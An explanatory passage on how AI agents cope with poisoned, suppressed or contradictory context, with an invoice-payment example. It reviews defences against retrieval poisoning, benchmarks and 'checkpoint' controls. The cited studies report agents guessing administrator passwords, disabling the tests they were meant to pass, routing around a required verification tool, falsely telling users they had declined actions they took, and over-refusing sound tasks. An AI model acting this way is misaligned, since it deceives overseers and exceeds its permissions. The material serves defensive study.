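The method needs more than half of the combinations to be free of bad passages. With one bad passage, 35 of the 56 are clean, which is enough, but with two, only 20 are. The certificate also covers less than RobustRAG's, because it limits how far a bad passage can move the averaged embedding but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Two clauses that differ only in the price, €22 or €25, have nearly the same embedding, so a small shift could still change the price in the answer.

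Tan and colleagues compared their method with others on HotpotQA's multi-article questions, with 20% of the passages poisoned. TrustRAG removes suspicious clusters of passages and uses the model's own knowledge to filter the rest. RAGForensics has a language model judge the passages in several rounds.

| Defence | Mistral-7B: correct, no attack | Correct, attack | Attacker's answer | Vicuna-7B: correct, no attack | Correct, attack | Attacker's answer |
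|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 17% | 48% | 55% | 23% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 56% | 24% | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 45% | 10% | 36% | 30% | 7% |
| RAGForensics | 45% | 46% | 10% | 51% | 51% | 6% |
| PRA-RAG | 49% | 37% | 3% | 50% | 49% | 0% |

PRA-RAG was best at blocking the attacker's answer, but with Mistral it gave fewer correct answers under attack than the other three defences. RobustRAG did surprisingly well with Mistral, given that it reads each passage separately. With Vicuna, it lost 11 points without any attack, but it lost even more on simpler questions, so the need to combine passages may not be the cause. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 for RobustRAG. Mistral and Vicuna are both small and several years old, and the ranking could be different for current models.

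#### Private facts

Results on public facts can make a filter look safer than it is. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested the TrustRAG filter on NeoQA, whose questions are about fictional news, so a model can't answer them from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A model can't answer questions about a company's contracts from memory either, so the company should test a defence on its own documents, without an attack, before relying on it.

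### Suppression

Suppression is the hardest aim to defend against because nothing in the remaining context is wrong. If an attacker hides the amendment, the contract is still genuine, its signature is valid, the order and the invoice agree with it, and a vote among the passages is unanimous for €25. The search missed the amendment by accident in the two-worlds argument, but an attacker can create the same situation on purpose. Estimates of recall then offer little protection, because even if a search finds 98% of all amendments, the attacker can choose which one it misses.

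An attacker can hide evidence from an agent without deleting it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) shows that a compromised search model can withhold supporting evidence and steer the agent's later queries. Adding documents can also hide evidence. If the agent reads only the top five passages and the amendment ranks fifth, one new passage ranked above it pushes it out. In *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) describe this displacement as a critical weakness that researchers have barely explored.

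#### How agents act when facts are missing

*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of suppression on ten models. Each of its 300 tasks has one version in which the requested action is allowed and one in which it is prohibited. In one task, the agent has to pay a registered request for $42,800. The approver's limit is $50,000 in the allowed version and $30,000 in the prohibited one. The researchers then removed facts such as the limit from every tool result and left everything else unchanged, so each remaining statement was true.

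The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent carried out a prohibited action at least once.

| Model | All facts available | Facts removed | Facts removed, audit source available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.0% | 53.7% | 20.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 75.7% | 88.3% | 87.7% |

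The second column somewhat overstates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues tried several omissions per task and counted a task if any one of them led to a prohibited action. Averaged over the omissions, GPT-6 Luna's rate was 7.9%. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were small, fast versions, and larger ones may do better.

In the last column, the agent could query an independent audit source that returned all the missing facts. On matched omissions, this reduced prohibited actions for all ten models, but only when they used it. GLM-4.7-Flash hardly improved because it often acted without querying the source. Rather than leave this choice to the model, a developer can make the query a fixed step before every payment.

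#### Making an absence visible

The audit source in the benchmark was always honest and complete. A company has to build its own audit source, and the people who could hide an amendment must not be able to change that source. For example, the legal department could issue its completeness statement as a signed daily list of every contract's amendments and their hashes. If an attacker removes a contract's entry, the signature no longer verifies.

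The attacker could still present the list from June, which correctly showed no amendments and has a valid signature. The agent should therefore reject any list more than a day old. It should also stop if no list arrives, since the attacker could otherwise avoid the check by suppressing the list. Proofs over committed snapshots can add evidence that an outside provider searched the archive honestly. None of this helps if the attacker kept the amendment from reaching the legal department. In that case, the buyer who negotiated the reduction is a good person to ask.

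## Do agents stop when their context is faulty?

An agent can still wrongly pay €10,000 when its context contains both the contract, which sets a price of €25, and the amendment that lowered the price to €22. For an agent to respond to a fault, the fault must be visible in its context, and the agent must recognise it and act differently as a result. The remedy depends on which of these steps fails. Better search helps if the fault isn't visible, and directly comparing the prices helps if the agent overlooks it. If the agent notices the conflict and pays anyway, something else has to stop the payment.

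Agents often carry on even when they have evidence that they should stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely stop using a source after judging it useless. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that they couldn't finish alone, for example because the source folder was read-only. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to know that it needed outside help, but in 33.5% it kept going until it ran out of steps. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

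### The same task with and without a fault

An agent that refuses every task would pass a test made up only of faulty ones, so a fair test must also include sound tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one fault in the request, the data or the tools. A model gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the sound task and abstains on the faulty one, by refusing or asking for clarification.

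A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If a model ignores the content and acts with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. Code checks whether the agent carried out the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges its final reply. Half of the pairs ask only for information, so GPT-5.4 alone judges those. Its verdicts matched the majority of human annotators on 196 of 200 replies.

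None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for first, with 59.5% and 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Gemini acted on more of the sound tasks than Opus (90.5% against 76.5%) but abstained on fewer of the faulty ones (65.4% against 79.0%). On average, the models acted on 80.6% of the sound tasks and abstained on 59.1% of the faulty ones.

The type of fault made a large difference:

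| Fault | What it might look like for an invoice | Pairs right, average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | The contract and the order give different prices | 28% |
| The request contradicts itself | "Pay in full, but hold back 10%" | 33% |
| The request is drastic and irreversible | "Pay every open invoice now" | 36% |
| The request has two meanings | "Clear this invoice" could mean pay it or cancel it | 39% |
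| A detail is missing | "Pay the filter invoice" when there are two | 51% |
| The data reveal a risk | The register entry says "do not pay" | 55% |
| A necessary tool fails | The register returns only errors | 56% |
| A necessary tool is missing | The agent has no access to the register | 67% |

Conflicting evidence, the most common problem in a payments office, was the hardest for the models. The best model in this category, Opus 4.7, got 40% of the pairs right. In one task, a location log placed the user at two points 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the examined models questioned this. Some called a verification tool that checked only the timestamps, then took its approval as proof that everything was in order. The label "conflict" is debatable here, because a car can cover 7 km in ten minutes. However, human reviewers rated 94–98% of a sample of pairs as well designed.

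For three types of fault (conflicting evidence, failing tools and risks in the data), the agent can discover the problem only during the run. Liu and colleagues identified when each fault first appeared in a tool result. In 74% of the failures, the agent went ahead after the fault had appeared. In 23% the fault never appeared, and in 3% the agent acted before the fault appeared.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly notice these faults but fail to comply. The evidence does not establish this, because a model can receive a tool result without recognising what is wrong with it. Whether or not the agents noticed the faults, more searching would not have helped in most of these cases.

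### An apology doesn't bring the money back

In 115 (2.6%) of the runs on faulty tasks, the agent took an action it should have refused and then told the user it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the faulty tasks that involved changing data. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user without a flight.

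Similarly, recovering a bank transfer depends on the bank or the recipient, and a fraudster won't return the money. If the agent falsely claims that it didn't pay, recovery becomes even less likely, because someone who reads only its replies will believe that no payment took place. An accounts department should therefore check the log of tool calls rather than rely on the agent's description of what it did.

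Models don't seem to become more careful when an action has lasting effects. They abstained on 58.5% of the faulty tasks that involved changing data, compared with 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. The balance check worked because it was outside the model, but it wasn't designed to catch faulty context.

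### Conflicts with a user who insists

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks in which a simulated user talks to the agent over several turns. Each of its three domains has a different kind of conflict. In the first, the user states a false fact, such as that sushi comes from Korea, and asks for a tariff based on it. In the shop tasks, the customer's email address matches a record but the name doesn't. In the personal assistant tasks, the user asks for something that newer records contradict, such as calling a number marked "Not in Use". To succeed, the agent must point out the conflict without revealing or changing protected data.

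| Model | False fact (71 tasks) | Wrong identity (93) | Outdated record (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 51% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38% | 46% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 12% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 62% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |

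A model's score on one kind of conflict is a poor predictor of its score on another. Gemini 3 Flash was best with outdated records and worst with false facts. The identity tasks are the closest to a supplier's request to change its bank details, and even the best model failed more than a quarter of them. Making the false name look less like the real one didn't help. Every task contains a conflict, so the benchmark can't measure how often these models would raise a needless objection. Each model also had only one attempt per task.

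Some agents also gave up a correct conclusion under pressure. GPT-5.1, for example, worked out that a phone number had expired, then used it because the user insisted. A supplier who keeps asking for payment to a new account could exploit this. Lyu and colleagues recommend that the tools enforce identity and permission checks, whatever the model has concluded.

### When a tool returns a wrong result

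In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) took correct tool results, altered only the part that mattered, and gave them to 14 models. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Override of correct answers |
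|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary written by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the better measure of overreliance because agents search for answers they don't know. An agent has little chance of rejecting a false contract price in search results, but it can calculate that 400 × €25 is €10,000, so it should object if the calculator returns €10,800.

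The models' reasoning suggests that they can recognise a fault without acting on it. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, 88–96% of their reasoning traces mentioned a conflict and 64–73% contained the correct value. Yet across searches and calculations, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. The reasoning of two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but OpenAI provides only summaries of that reasoning, which may omit such mentions.

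Six models adopted 40% of wrong calculations that came from their own tool calls, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, a company that tests its agent by pasting faulty records into a chat may greatly underestimate how often the agent will accept such records from its own tools.

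### When the conversation contains old mistakes

An agent that handles several invoices in one session accumulates failed calls, earlier suppliers' numbers and abandoned plans. In *When History Lies*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how such leftovers affect an agent's next step. They took airline and retail customer service conversations and inserted a misleading episode before the latest request, keeping the request, the tools and the correct next action the same. In one episode, a call failed because it used the field name "paymentId" instead of "payment_id".

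The inserted episodes reversed 32.1% of the decisions that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had got right with the original history. When the episode concerned a different customer or booking, the model often copied the wrong identifier into its call.

The table shows a balanced score, the average of how often the model made a complete, correct tool call when it needed one and how often it made no call when it didn't need one.

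| Model | Misleading history | Original history | Summary of the reliable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 84% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 72% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 58% | 66% |

The misleading episodes harmed the two larger models less, but all four models did best when a short summary of the reliable facts replaced the history. An invoice agent can get a similar benefit if the system starts a new context for each invoice and fills it only with fields it has just read from their sources.

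### Do newer models stop more reliably?

The newest models in *AgentAbstain* date from spring 2026, and KC-Bench includes several from 2025. Yang and colleagues repeated part of their search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models still adopted about half of the plausible errors, and they abandoned 33–40% of their correct answers when given false results.

More recently, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *From Evidence to Action*. In 86 of their 656 cases, the model only has to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to investigate and then either act or refrain.

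| Task | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action | 97.7% | 96.5% |
| Investigate, then don't act | 63.4% | 65.7% |
| Investigate, then take one correct action | 60.3% | 52.7% |

The lower scores don't all represent harmful actions, because an agent also fails if it refuses before finishing its investigation or takes the right action without first reading the evidence for it. The rows also cover different cases. But Lin and colleagues found that once an agent had the required evidence, it usually carried out a single action correctly, so the weakness was acting or stopping too early. The low success rates on CLASHarness also suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem.

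### Telling the model to be careful

A cautionary instruction is the simplest remedy. Liu and colleagues added one to every task, telling the model to verify the request and the tool results, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. The table shows the results before and after they added it.

| Model | Abstained on faulty tasks | Needlessly refused sound tasks | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% → 75% | 5% → 12% | 40% → 63% |
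| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% → 67% | 8% → 10% | 37% → 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% → 93% | 19% → 41% | 59% → 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that acted too readily and made the cautious one worse. A measure from signal detection theory shows why:

d′ = z(share of faulty tasks refused) − z(share of sound tasks refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a higher d′ means the model is better at telling faulty tasks from sound ones. The value of d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini 3 Flash but only from 1.73 to 1.77 for Opus 4.7, which mostly became more reluctant to act. The researchers wrote the instruction with the benchmark's types of fault in mind, so an ordinary developer's instruction might help less.

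Prompts did less against wrong tool results. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of wrong search results from 75% to 70% and of wrong calculations from 40% to 30%. Accuracy barely fell when the tools were right. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption of wrong search results to 68%, but accuracy with correct search results fell from 94% to 91%. Labelling the false search results as "low" reliability lowered adoption to 70%, but a system can apply such a label only if it already suspects the source.

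Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop seems to work better than a warning. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the task to a person, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. However, agents also handed over a few tasks that they could have finished. One small model rarely used the tool, and 35.7% of the handover notes only partly described the agent's progress, which makes it harder for the next person to continue.

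### Training the model to resist

Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods on three open models, with mixed results. The most successful method trained the models to prefer answers that resisted a false search result over answers that adopted it. For Qwen3-30B, this lowered the adoption rate from 83.1% to 78.4%, but accuracy when search results were correct also fell by 1.7 points. Training on examples of successful resistance didn't reliably reduce adoption.

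Wu and colleagues had more success with misleading histories. A teacher model receives a summary of the reliable facts, while a student model receives the misleading history and writes its own response. At each word, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After training, the student works without the teacher or the summary.

| Qwen3-1.7B with misleading histories | Correct call when needed | No call when not needed |
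|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58% | 36% |
| Ordinary training on correct responses | 34% | 98% |
| Training with the informed teacher | 91% | 83% |

Ordinary training made the model too reluctant to call tools. When it needed one, it called the right tool only 54% of the time, down from 90%, and more than a third of those calls had wrong arguments. This model would have scored best of the three on a test that counted only unwanted actions. The teacher method avoids this problem, but the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a company can use the method only if it can train the model itself.

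### A checkpoint outside the model

A checkpoint is a program that runs between the model and a tool and blocks a call until specified conditions are met. The model can propose a payment but can't skip the checks, no matter how convincing an email in its context is.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested a checkpoint on 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server administration. Before each call, it checked that all required fields were present, that it could confirm the state of the system, and that the user had authorised the action, which a separate language model judged. If a check failed, the checkpoint identified the missing condition and had the agent ask the user, look again or hand over to a person.

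Each cell below gives the share of hazardous tasks that the agent blocked, then the share of authorised tasks that it completed.

| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
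| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

The checkpoint blocked the most hazards for every model, and the results were much more uniform than with a prompt. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o and both Claude models refused nearly everything, even after the user had given permission. The checkpoint itself can't explain the high completion rates in the last column, because it can only block calls, not make a model act. The three conditions used different system prompts, which probably made the models more willing to proceed when the checkpoint was there. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one counts for about four percentage points.

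These rates would still create a lot of needless work in an accounts department. Suppose 2% of 20,000 invoices a year are faulty, and a checkpoint stops 90% of the faulty ones and 8% of the others. It then correctly stops 360 payments and needlessly stops 1,568, which is more than four false alarms for each faulty invoice caught. A person who has to review that many stopped payments may start approving them without looking.

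#### Checks written as code

This drawback comes largely from judging vague conditions, and code can check exact ones more reliably. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checkpoints for an airline agent that read the database before each change and test the proposed call against a written rule, such as whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The checkpoints only read data and call no other model. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies the idea to a car assistant. The system holds a command to turn on the air conditioning until the agent has read the window positions. It also blocks any identifier that hasn't appeared in the agent's context, so the agent can't use an invented one.

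*NOMOS* (2026) compares such code with a language model that checks each call. Task success didn't differ significantly, but the language model made 347 extra calls and lengthened the runs by 74%. When a locally run model did the checking, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with the code.

Whether a check raises false alarms depends on what it compares the action with. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes exact checks, which never reject a valid action, from comparisons with an imperfect reference, which produce all the false alarms. For example, a check for whether an invoice has already been paid can be exact if the payment records are accurate. Judging whether an amount is unusual for the supplier involves guesswork, so that check is better used to give a warning than to block the payment.

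### A checkpoint for the filter invoice

Suppose the 400 filters arrived on 10 July, the invoice is for €10,000, and the agent proposes to pay it. The checkpoint reads every source itself, so a stale or missing document in the agent's context doesn't affect its check.

| Check | What the checkpoint finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The legal department's list of amendments is from today, and its signature is valid | One amendment, which is in the archive with the right hash | Pass |
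| The invoice's unit price equals the price in force on the delivery date | €25 on the invoice, €22 from 1 July in the amendment | Fail |
| The warehouse has received the invoiced quantity | 400 received, 400 invoiced | Pass |
| The lines add up to the total | 400 × €25 = €10,000 | Pass |
| The amount is within the current limit, or a signed approval names this invoice and amount | Limit of €20,000 | Pass |
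| The supplier's account in the register hasn't changed recently, or someone has confirmed the change by phone | Unchanged for two years | Pass |
| Nobody has paid this invoice | No payment recorded | Pass |

The checkpoint blocks the payment and returns the reason: "unit price 25.00, price in force 22.00, see amendment 1". The agent asks the supplier for a corrected invoice. When the supplier sends one for €8,800, the checkpoint runs all seven checks again and releases the payment. The agent doesn't have to recognise the conflict or resist a supplier who insists on €25.

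This works only if every route to the bank passes through the checkpoint. In one *AgentAbstain* task, Claude Opus 4.7 got around a required verification step by using a different tool. Someone also has to enter each amendment's price and start date as data, because the comparison needs two numbers. *VReAct* (2026) notes that determinism makes results repeatable but doesn't make them correct. For example, all seven checks would pass if the legal department had never received the amendment.

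Each added check also stops some sound payments. If each of the seven checks wrongly rejects 1% of sound payments, independently of the others, together they stop 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8% of them. The department should record which check caused each stop and whether the stop was justified. If the rule about recent account changes delays fifty genuine suppliers for every fraud it catches, the department may still want to keep it. A rounding rule that causes as many delays but prevents only errors of a few cents should be loosened or removed.
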